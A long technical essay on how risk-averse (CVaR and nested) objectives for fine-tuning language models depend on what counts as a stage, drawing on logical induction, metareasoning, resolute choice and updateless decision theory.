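RA-RLHF, the method of *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), applies CVaR once, to the total reward of a response. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, extend it to a single model whose level of caution the user can set. Training maximises

E_x[ CVaR_α( G(x, Y) ) ]

where x is a prompt, Y is a random response to it, and G is the response's reward less a penalty for drift. For a given distribution of responses and rewards, it makes no difference how the tokenizer cuts them up.

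This objective still treats the prompt and the response as separate stages. It averages over prompts, so it is risk-neutral about which prompt arrives, but it applies CVaR to the responses within each prompt. A single CVaR over prompts and responses together would concentrate on the most dangerous prompts.

Liu and colleagues tested a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on a task where it should avoid harmful responses. They averaged the scores of the worst fifth of responses, with higher scores for safer text. The untrained model scored −2.83. An RA-RLHF model trained with α = 0.9, which is close to ordinary averaging, scored 5.57, and one trained with α = 0.1 scored 8.48. Their adjustable model scored 8.54. The scores come from a learned model of harm, and Liu and colleagues caution that such models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. Still, the results suggest that risk-averse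 training can improve the worst responses without treating tokens as stages. They are not directly comparable with the Ra-DPO results, which come from other tasks and measures.

Methods with "token-level risk" in their names do not always use a nested risk measure. In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) score each token in a rejected response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the reference model. They then add a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss for tokens whose scores are far above the median. The method has no recursion and does not apply a risk measure to what the model might have written instead. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) also only weights tokens, giving altitudes and runways in air traffic messages more weight in the loss than radio frequencies.

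### What the risk measure acts on

In Zhang and colleagues' recursion, Φ applies to V(xa), the value of the text after the model has added token a. Once the model has chosen the token, the new text is fixed and V(xa) is a single number. The CVaR of a fixed number is that number, so if we read the recursion literally, Φ has no effect and the recursion gives the ordinary expected reward.

The uncertainty enters in the derivation of the loss, where the proof replaces the value of a text inside Φ with the value of that text followed by a randomly drawn token. The two are equal if Φ is an expectation, but generally not if it is CVaR. In the finished loss, Φ acts on the reference model's sampling. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this change.

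It is odd for an agent to be cautious about its own sampling, since the tokens are its actions. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that always choosing the most probable token makes the completed text deterministic, so the agent could remove the uncertainty itself. The token stages would then stop mattering, although the consequences of the text would be as uncertain as before. A designer has more reason to worry about sampling, because a model that is usually harmless may occasionally produce a terrible response. But the distribution over whole responses already captures that risk.

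The uncertainty may instead be about the reward. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, treat reward scores as noisy estimates and define risk as the chance that optimisation produces a policy worse than the reference policy. They penalise changes to the policy more heavily where the estimates are less reliable. Adding a token to a text doesn't reveal whether those estimates were right. *Hista and Numca* (2026), for example, describes a process in which the reward comes only when the text ends. If this is the uncertainty that matters, it resolves when someone checks the finished text, and no token before that is a stage.

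A reader also usually reacts after a complete message, so in *ArCHer* the environment sends its reward at the end of each utterance. This favours stages between turns, though a designer can partly choose where a turn ends. The case for smaller stages is stronger if the reader watches the text appear and can interrupt.

### Written and received tokens

An agent's context also contains tokens that it did not write, such as user messages and tool results, which can give it information about the world. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) treats transitions between states as deterministic, except that the next state can be random if a tool introduces randomness.

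However, received tokens often arrive in blocks. Suppose a tool returns the results of both coin flips in one message, and the software adds the whole message to the context before the model writes anything else. Then there is one stage and the gamble is worth 0.5, even if the tokenizer splits the message into ten tokens. If the agent has to call the tool once for each coin, there are two stages and the gamble is worth 0.

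Written tokens appear one at a time, but they directly reveal only what the sampler drew, unless they also record the steps of a calculation. A recursion that counts every token as a stage would treat the ten tokens of the tool's message as ten separate discoveries.

### One token or two

How text is divided into tokens is also partly arbitrary. Suppose a model writes the two coins as letters, each H or T with equal probability, and earns 1 for every H. If its vocabulary contains only the single letters, it draws two tokens and the nested value is 0. If its vocabulary contains only the four possible pairs, it draws one token and the value is 0.5. A reader could not tell the two models apart from the finished text alone.

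Adding one token to the vocabulary can change the nested value. Suppose a vocabulary of single letters gains a token for TT, which the model always uses for that pair. After a first token of H, the worst half of the outcomes is still 1. A first token of T now means that H must follow, which also gives 1, while TT gives 0. The first token therefore leads to 0 with probability one-quarter and to 1 with probability three-quarters. The worst half of that distribution averages 0.5, so the nested value rises from 0 to 0.5. Adding a token for HH instead leaves it at 0. Real tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones, so a nested value could depend on how common a word was in the text used to build the tokenizer.

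This also affects Ra-DPO's risk term. Suppose the reference model gives H and T equal probability and the trained model gives H a probability of 0.75. The log ratio is −0.41 for H and 0.69 for T. If Φ averages the largest half of the log ratios, D is 1.39 with single letters but 0.84 with pairs. TDPO's KL divergence is 0.29 in both cases. Some of the difference may cancel in training, because the loss compares the totals for two responses.

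The *entropic risk measure*, which Zhang and colleagues also use, avoids this problem. It amounts to expected utility with an exponential utility function. With its parameter set to 1, the two letters are worth 0.76 under either vocabulary.

Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers face a related difficulty. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) uses a panel of models of different sizes to estimate how much computation each token needs, and it regroups every model's tokens into words. Each word takes the highest score among its tokens, even though no single model in the panel may be able to predict all of them. Words could also serve as common stages for a nested measure, but the regrouping relies on spaces to find them, and some languages do not put spaces between words.

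Some systems produce several tokens in one pass. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and a large model checks them together, accepting as many as it can. The standard method leaves the probabilities of the text unchanged, so the nested value also stays the same if each token is a stage, but it can change with the quality of the small model's guesses if each pass is a stage. Other models fill in many positions at once and revise them in no fixed order, so the finished text does not show which part came first.

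## Completed computations as stages

When a language model multiplies two long numbers step by step, it ends with an answer it did not have before, although the numbers already implied it. A designer who counts only sensor readings or tool results as stages would find no stage here, because no information came from outside. On a broader view, any event that changes the agent's beliefs is a stage, including the end of a calculation. The ideas behind this view come from work on belief or on the resources that thinking uses, rather than on nested valuations, so using them to define stages extends them.

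### Beliefs that change through thought

Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of learning. If A logically implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated a digit of pi.

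They also describe a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If a coin toss we did not see determined the input, our uncertainty is empirical and thinking will not help. If we have everything we need but have not yet worked out the answer, we face *logical uncertainty*, which concerns facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not computed.

The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the difficulty by 1950. He later used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change through thought alone. In chess, for example, perfect play from a given position has a fixed result, yet a player's odds of winning rise and fall as she analyses the position, before any piece moves.

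In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that the theory of personal probability, which treats probabilities as one person's degrees of belief, should require a person to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one. Proving a theorem then becomes a way of learning, much like making an observation. In the same year, Leonard Savage called for extending the theory to account for the effort of thinking.

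Hacking's proposal removes a requirement that nobody could meet. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it leaves open what the probabilities should be before there is a proof. Recursive evaluation requires those probabilities because it weighs the possible results of a computation before the computation has run.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their reasoner can use a slow process that proves theorems one after another. On each day n, the reasoner assigns a probability Pₙ(φ) to every sentence φ in a formal language. They treat this probability as the market price of a share that pays a dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50 per cent means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

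Imaginary traders then look for mistakes in the prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that can be generated in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. Suppose the reasoner priced "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n. A trader could keep selling shares in these sentences forever, gaining about 20 cents per share on average. If no polynomial-time method predicts the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute such prices, roughly by combining the traders into one and finding prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading.

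A logical inductor can change the probability it assigns to a sentence long before anyone proves or refutes it. If a program has only ever produced outputs in a narrow range, the inductor may lower the probability of every sentence that predicts an output outside that range. It can also learn that two claims about a program's output exclude each other, and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 1, while the output is still unknown. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, describes this as outpacing deduction. So if every change of belief is a stage, the stages include new hunches about unfinished computations as well as finished computations.

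One result about logical inductors makes computations look much like observations. An agent that updates on sensor readings by Bayes' rule never expects its probability to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it should already have changed that probability. Logical inductors have approximately this property with respect to their own later prices, and the approximation becomes exact in the limit. Over the long run, then, days of computation behave like the steps of a filtration.

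But they do not tell a designer where the stages are. A day in this theory is only a counter. The guarantees hold in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Two logical inductors could therefore disagree about when the 87,653rd digit became settled, and about every other belief they held in their first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm is not a decision-making algorithm, because it does not choose what to think about.

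### What a computation is worth

Choosing what to think about is the subject of *rational metareasoning*, which Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, helped to found. They treat a computation as a kind of action. Its benefit is that it may lead the agent to do something better than it would have done otherwise, and its cost is usually time. In a simple form,

value of computation = E[value of the best action afterwards] − value of the best action now − cost

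An agent may bet on whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. It considers the two equally likely, so betting now has an expected value of 0, the same as declining. If it computes the digit first, it will bet correctly and win 1. If the computation takes 0.2 off the payoff, computing first yields a net gain of 0.8.

Every number in the calculation stays the same if the digit is replaced with a coin under a cup, and the computation with a sensor reading that reduces the payoff by 0.2. Before it acts, a bounded agent has a list of things it could find out, the probability it assigns to each possible answer, and the amount by which finding out each thing would reduce its payoff. It should do the same thing next whether it would get the answer from an observation or a proof. This is the main argument for counting computations as stages,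 and it is a good one. If a nested agent applies its risk measure afresh when a sensor reading changes its prospects, it is hard to see why it should not do so when a proof changes them by the same amount.

Counting only outside inputs as stages also has an awkward consequence. Suppose the agent can either work out a sum itself or send it to a calculator. The calculator's reply would be a stage, but the agent's own result would not. An engineer who moved the arithmetic from the calculator into the agent's main program would therefore remove a stage, even though the agent would learn the same fact at the same moment.

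Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass also treat logical and empirical uncertainty alike, but their model of decision-making does not need stages. The agent chooses a program rather than an action, and its utility depends partly on the computing resources the program uses. If the agent does not know what a program will output or how long it will take, it treats this like any other uncertainty about the world. At least in the basic version of the model, the agent compares only complete programs. A result reached partway through a program affects what the program does next, but the agent does not value that result separately. So one can accept that an unread sensor and an unfinished proof are alike without having to count either as a stage.

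### Impossible worlds

A filtration can represent learning how a coin under a cup landed by separating the world with heads from the world with tails. A filtration over consistent worlds cannot represent learning whether the digit of pi is odd or even, because the answer is the same in all of them. To make the computation a stage, a designer has to add inconsistent worlds that the agent cannot yet rule out.

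In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020) show how to build such a set of worlds from an agent's judgements about sentences. One example uses Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment in which 85 per cent of subjects thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suppose a subject gives probability 3/4 to "feminist", 1/2 to "bank teller and feminist" and 1/4 to "bank teller". A model with three worlds and ordinary probabilities can match these numbers if in one world Linda is "a bank teller and a feminist" but not "a bank teller".

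A different model fits the same bets equally well. In this model every world obeys logic, but the agent's degrees of belief are not probabilities, and a set of worlds may get a lower number than one of its subsets. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that, for a large class of behaviour, an agent's bets fit both a model that places its mistakes in its logic and one that places them in its handling of probability.

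They do not discuss stages, but their result is a problem for identifying the stages from an agent's behaviour. Suppose the subject works out that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the first model she rules out a world, just as she would after an observation, but in the second there is no world to rule out and only her numbers change. The first model doesn't describe her learning very well either, since ruling out the illogical world would leave her certain that Linda is a feminist.

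A software designer can stipulate what counts as a stage, because somebody has to list what the program treats as possible. The stages follow from that list, so designers who write different lists will get different stages.

### Where one computation ends

An engineer can identify the moment when a camera delivers a frame, but a computation consists of smaller computations, each of which also finishes. To find a digit of pi, for example, a program adds up thousands of terms, and each addition takes several machine instructions. The designer of a chess program can count the examination of all the moves from a position as one computation, or count each move separately so that the program can stop when a few of them have given a good estimate.

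This already causes problems for agents that maximise expected utility. Finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so such agents take shortcuts. A student's notes on Russell and Wefald's book, at CogSci Summaries, say that the agent looks only one computation ahead and assumes it will act as soon as that computation ends. Suppose the agent can bet on whether two distant digits of pi are both odd or both even. Learning one digit doesn't change the odds, so an agent that looks one digit ahead sees no benefit and stops. If it treats finding both digits as a single computation, it sees that the computation would win the bet. The paper *Learning to Select Computations* starts from the observation that the true value of a computation lies between the short-sighted estimate and the value of learning everything.

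The size of the steps affects only how closely an expected-utility agent estimates a gamble's true value, but for a nested agent the steps change the value itself. Suppose a nested agent values a gamble at the average of the worst half of its prospects. It will receive 1 if a long proof is valid and nothing otherwise, and it is 75 per cent confident in the proof. If it learns the verdict in one stage, the worst half consists of the quarter of cases where the proof fails and a quarter where it succeeds, so the gamble is worth 0.5. If it also receives a report halfway through the check, the report is equally likely to make it certain that the proof is valid or to reduce its confidence to 50 per cent. The gamble would be worth 1 after the good news and 0 after the bad. The bad news makes up the worst half of the agent's prospects, so the gamble is worth 0 before the report arrives.

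Smaller steps reduce the gamble's value further. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident, and each step of the check raises or lowers its confidence by one percentage point, with equal chances, until it reaches 0 or 100. The worst half of each step's outcomes is the fall, so the agent, working backwards, values the gamble as if its confidence would fall 99 times in a row, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁹. If there is time for 99 steps, the gamble is worth 0, compared with 0.98 if the check gives only a single verdict at the end.

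One could reply that most steps of a real calculation give the agent no information about the payoff, so they are not stages. For example, computing the thousandth term of a series for pi leaves the probability of an odd digit at one half. This reduces the problem, but it makes the stages depend on how much the agent can infer from partial results. A program that learned to judge from partial results whether a proof was going well would have stages that a program without this ability lacks, and under the worst-half average it could value the same proof at 0 instead of 0.98. It would be odd to penalise an agent for learning something early when it has nothing to decide in the meantime.

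In a filtration, knowledge only grows, but programs routinely discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when needed. The recalculation changes the agent's beliefs just as the first calculation did. If it counts as a stage, the record of what the agent knows is no longer a filtration, and the standard recursion does not apply without a further rule about forgetting.

### Two uncomputed bits

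Two distant digits of pi can replace the two coins from the beginning. Each digit pays 1 if it is odd and nothing if it is even. An agent that has computed neither digit gives the four combinations equal odds, as it did with the coins.

If the program computes one digit and then the other, the case is the same as seeing the coins in turn, and the gamble is worth 0.

The program could instead begin by testing whether the total is 2, which is equivalent to testing whether the product of the two digits is odd. If the total is 2, the agent has 2. If it is not, which has probability three quarters, the total is 0 with probability one third and 1 with probability two thirds. The worst half of that distribution has probability one third at 0 and one sixth at 1, so it averages 1/3. At the start, the agent therefore faces a three-quarters chance of a value of 1/3 and a one-quarter chance of 2. The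 worst half of this distribution consists entirely of 1/3, so the gamble is worth 1/3.

The program could instead begin by testing whether the total is 0. If it is, the agent gets nothing. If not, the total is 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so the worst half of the outcomes is worth 1. At the start, the agent therefore faces a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 3/4 chance of 1, and the gamble is worth 1/2.

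| What the program does first | What it does next | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Computes one digit | Computes the other digit | 0 |
| Tests whether the total is 2 | Finds the total | 1/3 |
| Tests whether the total is 0 | Finds the total | 1/2 |

The value also depends on the later steps. If the program finds that the total is not 2 and then computes the digits one at a time, instead of finding the total in one step, the value drops from 1/3 to 0. The same change makes no difference after the test for a total of 0.

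In every version, the agent ends up knowing the total and has no choice to make along the way. By Russell and Wefald's standard, these computations have no value because none can improve an action. Yet a nested agent that could rearrange its own program would give up as much as 0.5 to test for 0 first instead of going through the digits in turn. In other cases, such an agent will accept a loss to avoid information altogether.

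It is somewhat unfair to hold this against computations alone, since a designer could fit a sensor that reports whether both coins show heads before it reports either coin, and the same three values would appear. But a sensor is installed equipment, and changing what it reports takes some effort. A programmer chooses the order of two calculations whenever she writes them, usually for speed or out of habit, and an optimising compiler may reverse that order without her knowing.

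The order the program followed is also unclear. To test whether the product is odd, a routine will normally compute both digits and multiply them, so both are in memory before the test returns its answer. Whether the agent learned the digits before the test result depends on whether the part of the program that calculates values can read the digits from inside the routine. The buffer raised the same problem, but here no outside message marks a natural boundary.

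Many machines would compute the two digits at the same time on separate processors. The gamble is then worth 0.5 if both results reach the evaluator together, but 0 if one arrives a microsecond earlier and the program reads it at once. When the gambles are unequal, it also matters which result arrives first. The coin and the spinner were worth 1 with the coin first and 0.5 with the spinner first. Two calculations with the same odds and payoffs as the coin and the spinner would be worth 0.75 if each were equally likely to finish first and the agent learned the order only when the first result arrived. An unrelated program that slowed one of the processors would change that value.

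### Taking the geometric mean across members

A finished computation can also change the value under rules other than the worst-half average. Scott Garrabrant has proposed *geometric rationality*, which models an agent as a group of members with different utilities. In his provisional definition, each member first calculates its expected utility. The group then combines the results with a geometric mean, which for two members of equal weight is the square root of the product. Because a product is small when either factor is small, the group avoids plans that leave any member with very little.

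Garrabrant illustrates the rule with a married couple. Bob would like to live in Boston and Alice in Atlanta, and Bob's preference is stronger. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, his first choice. Suppose that Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 0.2, 0.8 and 1 to Bob, and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 to Alice. Without the chance of the job, Boston has the higher geometric mean, at 0.57 against 0.40 for Atlanta. With it, Atlanta is the better fallback, at 0.635 against 0.620, because Bob already does so well out of California. The couple therefore violates the independence axiom. Garrabrant thinks they should keep to the plan and move to Atlanta if there is no offer, which means evaluating the policy as a whole. Nobody has found a satisfactory way for an agent to do the same with the results of its own computations.

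Suppose a single bit decides which of two equally weighted members gets 1 and which gets 0. Before anyone knows the bit, each member expects 1/2, so the geometric mean is 1/2. If the bit is settled first, one member has 1 and the other has 0. The geometric mean is then 0 for either value of the bit, so the value at the start is also 0. The group would refuse a sure 0.3 for each member instead if it took the expectations first, but accept it if it settled the bit first.

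The group arguably still faces a lottery when the bit is the parity of a digit of pi that neither member has computed. A sceptic could object that the digit has the same parity in every consistent world, so one member was always going to get 0 and the value was 0 from the beginning. But much the same is true of a coin that has already landed under a cup, and few people would deny that this is a fair way to divide something. Most of the random numbers that computers use are also calculated from a starting value, so someone who accepts a simulated coin toss as a lottery, even when the starting value is on file, already accepts that logical uncertainty is enough.

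The better reason for caution is that the odds reflect the members' uncertainty rather than a property of the digit. The result of a coin toss under a cup is hidden from everyone until somebody lifts the cup, but a member with a faster computer may know the digit before the group agrees to use it. It seems reasonable to treat the digit as a lottery as long as neither member can feasibly compute it, which depends on their hardware as well as on pi.

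Geometric means are not the cause of the sensitivity to stages. If the group also used a geometric mean for its uncertainty about the bit, it would in effect be maximising the expected logarithm of utility, since

geometric mean of u = exp(E[log u])

and an expectation comes out the same however one divides it into stages. Let the bit give one member 4 and the other 1. An ordinary average throughout gives 2.5 in either order, and a geometric mean throughout gives 2 in either order. The mixed rule gives 2.5 if the members take their expectations first, but 2 if the bit is settled first. The difference arises because the two kinds of average do not commute. It also has a fixed direction. The geometric mean is concave, so for a given plan, settling a bit before combining the members can lower the mixed value but never raise it. The worst-half average offers no such regularity, as the coin and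 the spinner showed.

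## Evaluating whole policies instead of stages

In the earlier examples, the value of a gamble depended on how it was staged because the agent evaluated its position partway through. An agent can avoid this by evaluating only complete policies. It works out the distribution of final outcomes that each policy would produce, picks the policy with the best distribution, and carries it out.

In the notation of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a decision tree t and a strategy s, which is a policy for that tree, together determine a lottery L(t, s) over final outcomes. The paper assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but the notation works with any rule V for valuing one-stage lotteries. Policy-level evaluation chooses

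s* = the strategy s with the highest V(L(t, s))

and the agent applies V once to each strategy, before anything happens.

The two-coin gamble offers no choices, so it has only one strategy. By the worst-half average, it is worth 0.5 whether the agent sees the coins together or one at a time, because L(t, s) does not include how the agent learned the outcome. For the same reason, the gamble on two uncomputed digits of pi is worth 0.5 whichever test the program runs first, and the gamble on the coin and the spinner is worth 0.75 in either order.

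### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen developed this approach in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* and called it *resolute choice*. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, summarizes it. A resolute agent evaluates the whole tree before any uncertainty resolves, commits to the best plan, and follows it without reevaluating along the way.

In the coin problem from the beginning, tails pays 3, while heads leads to a choice between a sure 0.5 and a second toss for 2 or nothing. A resolute agent gambles after heads, as planned, although the second toss on its own is worth 0 to it. Its choice depends on the 3 it would have received after tails, so it gives up consequentialism. The essay uses this example to answer Hammond, because an agent that drops consequentialism can violate independence and still keep to its plans.

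In a comment on the essay, Elliott Thornley draws on the philosopher Johan Gustafsson to pose a dilemma for the resolute agent. If the agent still prefers the sure 0.5 after seeing heads, it acts against its own preference. If its preference has changed to fit the plan, nobody has defended the preference it started with. The essay's author replies that a resolute agent's preference concerns the whole trajectory and never changes. On this view, the dilemma arises only if one assumes that the agent's real preference after seeing heads must ignore the tails outcome.

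This reply works better for software than for people. A program that looks up its next action in a stored policy has no preference after the coin lands heads unless its designer has added a routine that calculates one. If the program has such a routine and can rewrite its policy, Gustafsson's dilemma applies again.

The essay's own example of resoluteness is less convincing. *Ergodicity economics*, a research programme led by Ole Peters, ranks strategies by how fast an agent's wealth grows in the long run. If each bet multiplies the agent's wealth, the agent should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, and if each bet adds to it, expected wealth. The essay counts this agent as resolute because it evaluates the whole process at once. But one commenter points out that agents that obey independence also stick to their original plans. To show resoluteness, the example would need a case in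 which the agent follows its plan even though a fresh evaluation would favour something else.

### Updateless decision theory

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) also ranks whole policies. Most agents evaluate actions using probabilities that they update as evidence arrives. According to the LessWrong topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an updateless agent always maximises expected utility using its initial probabilities. It finds the policy that looked best at the outset and does whatever that policy prescribes for what it has observed.

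The essay quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the work on logical induction. Garrabrant thinks expected utility maximisation is a mistake. Every argument he knows in favour of it assumes that an agent stops caring about a possible world once an observation rules it out, but an updateless agent continues to care about such worlds.

Another commenter notes that a UDT agent still obeys independence when it ranks policies, because it ranks them by expected utility. The essay also discusses a 2012 defence of expected utility by Benja Fallenstein, who likewise imagines a perfect reasoner choosing between complete lookup tables. Ranking whole policies therefore doesn't settle which rule an agent should rank them by. It can also rank them by the worst-half average, as in the examples above.

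Such an agent does not need to store its policy. It can decide afresh at every step if it keeps track of the branches that did not happen. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, explains how *infra-Bayesian* agents do this. These agents judge each policy by the model that is worst for it, out of a set of models. After seeing a history h, the agent replaces each model with a pair:

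( P(h) × the model of what follows h, P(not h) × the expected utility if h had not happened )

The worst-half average fits this scheme if the set contains every model that at most doubles the probability of each outcome. In the coin problem, the second toss after heads is worth 2 × P(heads, heads) + 3 × P(tails). The worst model splits the probability evenly between winning and losing the second toss and gives none to tails on the first, so the value is 1. The sure amount is worth 0.5 × P(heads) + 3 × P(tails), which is lowest, at 0.5, when heads is certain, so the agent gambles, as it planned to. If the agent had thrown away the second part of each pair and evaluated the second toss alone, the worst model would have doubled the probability of losing from one half to 1, and the toss would have been worth 0, less than the sure amount.

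*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent built on this idea. In every cycle, it calculates the worst-case value of each policy in a list, samples an action from the best one, and updates its models when the next observation arrives. An agent can re-evaluate its policies in each cycle without departing from its plan, as long as the update preserves what the other branches contributed.

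### What a policy can respond to

The timing of observations can still affect the value of the best policy. Suppose the agent may turn the second coin over before the payment. If it sees that coin first, it can turn tails into heads, so the total is 1 or 2 and the gamble is worth 1, the average of the worst half. If it must decide without looking, turning the coin over doesn't change the odds, and the gamble is worth 0.5.

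This difference is reasonable, because seeing the coin lets the agent carry out a policy that it otherwise couldn't. Unless somebody else responds to the agent having it, extra information before a choice never lowers the value of the best policy, since the agent can ignore it.

But a policy maps observations to actions, so evaluating whole policies still requires deciding what counts as an observation. Suppose the second coin is the parity of an uncomputed digit of pi, and the agent can reverse the result. If a finished computation counts as an observation, the agent can adopt the policy of computing the digit and reversing an even result, and the gamble is worth 1. If only sensor readings count, the agent has two policies, to reverse the result or to leave it alone, and each is worth 0.5. However, the agent might compute the digit while choosing between those two policies. It would then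 pick the right one using a fact that appears in neither policy.

Diffractor defines an observation as any data that an agent can receive and that affects its actions. An observation is *plannable* if the agent could plan a response ahead of time, as it might for each possible camera image, and *unplanned* if the agent could not, or did not, write down a response in advance.

An agent makes many unplanned observations while choosing a policy. To fill in its table of responses, it may need to estimate the expected utility of making a sandwich when it is in the kitchen but not hungry, or the effect of its wartime decisions on the chance of war. If these estimates had been different, it would have chosen a different policy, so in a sense it observes them. But the finished table lists responses only to events in the environment, not to the estimates.

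A digit's parity can be plannable or unplanned, depending on the designer's choices rather than on the digit. The designer can easily write a table with one row for odd and another for even, which makes the parity plannable. If the designer leaves those rows out and the program computes the digit anyway, the parity is unplanned.

### The contracted and expanded trees

Diffractor represents the two kinds of observation with two trees. The *contracted tree* contains every finite sequence of observations from the environment. After each history h, the agent also has an *epistemic state* S_h, which includes the expected utilities it has calculated, its guesses about its own policy, and its beliefs about how its actions affect later observations. The *expanded tree* records these states as well. If the agent observes a and then b, its path through the expanded tree is

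S_∅, a, S_a, b, S_ab

where S_∅ is its epistemic state before it has observed anything.

A single node of the contracted tree corresponds to a huge number of nodes in the expanded tree, because the agent might reach many different conclusions from the same inputs. A plan on the expanded tree can therefore look random on the contracted one. After a given history, the agent's action depends on the results of its calculations, so it is uncertain what it will do until it has finished calculating.

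The contracted tree has only sensor readings as stages, while the expanded tree also has computations. An agent that evaluates whole policies doesn't have to value the nodes of either tree, but the designer still has to decide which tree the policies cover.

The expanded tree leaves less out, but one difficulty is its size. With n binary observations, a full table needs a response for each of 2ⁿ combinations. The agent also has to know how its response in one situation affects what happens in the others. Diffractor estimates that this takes about 2²ⁿ numbers, even with a simplifying assumption. For ten observations, that means 1,024 responses and about a million numbers. If the agent also plans for ten binary results of its own calculations, it needs about a million responses and a trillion numbers.

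The larger plan also creates new observations that it doesn't cover. Suppose the agent adds a row for "I have calculated that action A raises my utility by 0.03" and another for "I have calculated that action A lowers my utility by 0.02". To fill in the first row, it may have to estimate how acting on that calculation would affect its prospects in the situation described by the second. The table has no row for that estimate. The agent could add one, but choosing the larger policy would require still more estimates. Diffractor concludes that an agent cannot plan a response to everything, because to find a good policy it must see data about how policies perform without having planned how to react to that data.

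A designer could stop the process by letting the agent think for a while and then freezing its policy. Diffractor considers doing this with a logical inductor. The inductor's results before the freeze would be unplanned, while later observations from the environment would be plannable. This replaces many stages with a single boundary, but the designer has to choose where to put it, and the choice affects behaviour. Suppose an agent can exchange the gamble on two digits of pi for a sure 0.3. If it freezes its policy before computing either digit, the gamble is worth 0.5 and the agent refuses the exchange. If it first computes one digit and finds that it is even, the worst half of the remaining outcomes averages 0, and the agent accepts the exchange.

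### Garrabrant's hidden bit

An agent can also lose by computing something too soon. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that takes either 5 or 10. A bit b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows b, but an otherwise much more powerful predictor does not. If b is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would have taken 5 if b had been 0, the agent gets a large reward on top of what it takes. With a reward of 100, the main policies compare as follows.

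| Policy | Payoff if b is 0 | Payoff if b is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 if b is 0 and 10 if b is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |

An agent that already knows b chooses an action for that value of b, not one of these rows. If b is 0, it cannot get the reward, so it takes 10. If b is 1, the reward depends on what it would have done if b were 0, which it can no longer control, so it takes 10 again. The predictor foresees this, so the agent never gets the reward. Before it knew b, it would have wanted to commit to taking 5 whenever b was 0. Garrabrant calls this a failure of *reflective stability*, because the agent would prefer to replace its own way of making decisions.

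In Garrabrant's model, the agent learns b through the same process that supplies a logical inductor with proven theorems, so b represents a finished computation. If b were instead a coin toss that the agent had seen, an updateless agent would return to its original probability of one half, compare the policies, and choose the second. The predictor has its own logical inductor, which receives each bit after a long delay, and the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if given a false value.

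Garrabrant says that nobody knows how to combine updatelessness with this kind of uncertainty. A logical inductor has no Bayesian prior that the agent could go back to. It has earlier prices, but these reflect less computation about everything, including which policies are good. *Universal Inductors* describes an attempt to supply a suitable prior, using a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings that behaves like a logical inductor given no theorems. Garrabrant reports that this does not work for the purpose.

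He accepts that the example may look contrived but argues that similar cases are common. Someone who doesn't know a secret may still refuse to say so, even when this hurts them socially, because a habit of refusing will protect any secret they do have. Poker players face the same problem when they need to play strong and weak hands similarly.

Whether the agent prefers to commit depends on its rule for valuing gambles. By the worst-half average, the second policy is worth 5, so the agent prefers always taking 10. If it values gambles halfway between the mean and the worst-half average, the second policy is worth 31.25 and it prefers to commit. The obstacle therefore also affects some agents that do not maximise expected utility. Their evaluation starts afresh when they learn b, which ranking whole policies was meant to prevent.

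### Attempts to get around the obstacle

One compromise is to be updateless about observations but to update on computations. The agent then never has a reason to avoid thinking, though it gives up the reward in Garrabrant's example. Its behavior also depends on what counts as an observation and what counts as a computation, which engineers can change. If an engineer moved a sum from an external calculator into the agent's main program, the agent would stop being updateless about the answer.

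*UDT1.01* aims to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. Diffractor lets the agent respond to observations it hasn't planned for, but requires it to do at least as well as it would by committing in advance to an action based only on plannable information. To meet this requirement, the agent plans which algorithm to run after each plannable history, and that algorithm handles any unplanned data. Diffractor shows that, under certain assumptions, mixing a little of the UDT1.01 algorithm into any such plan does at least as well as mixing in the same amount of any other algorithm.

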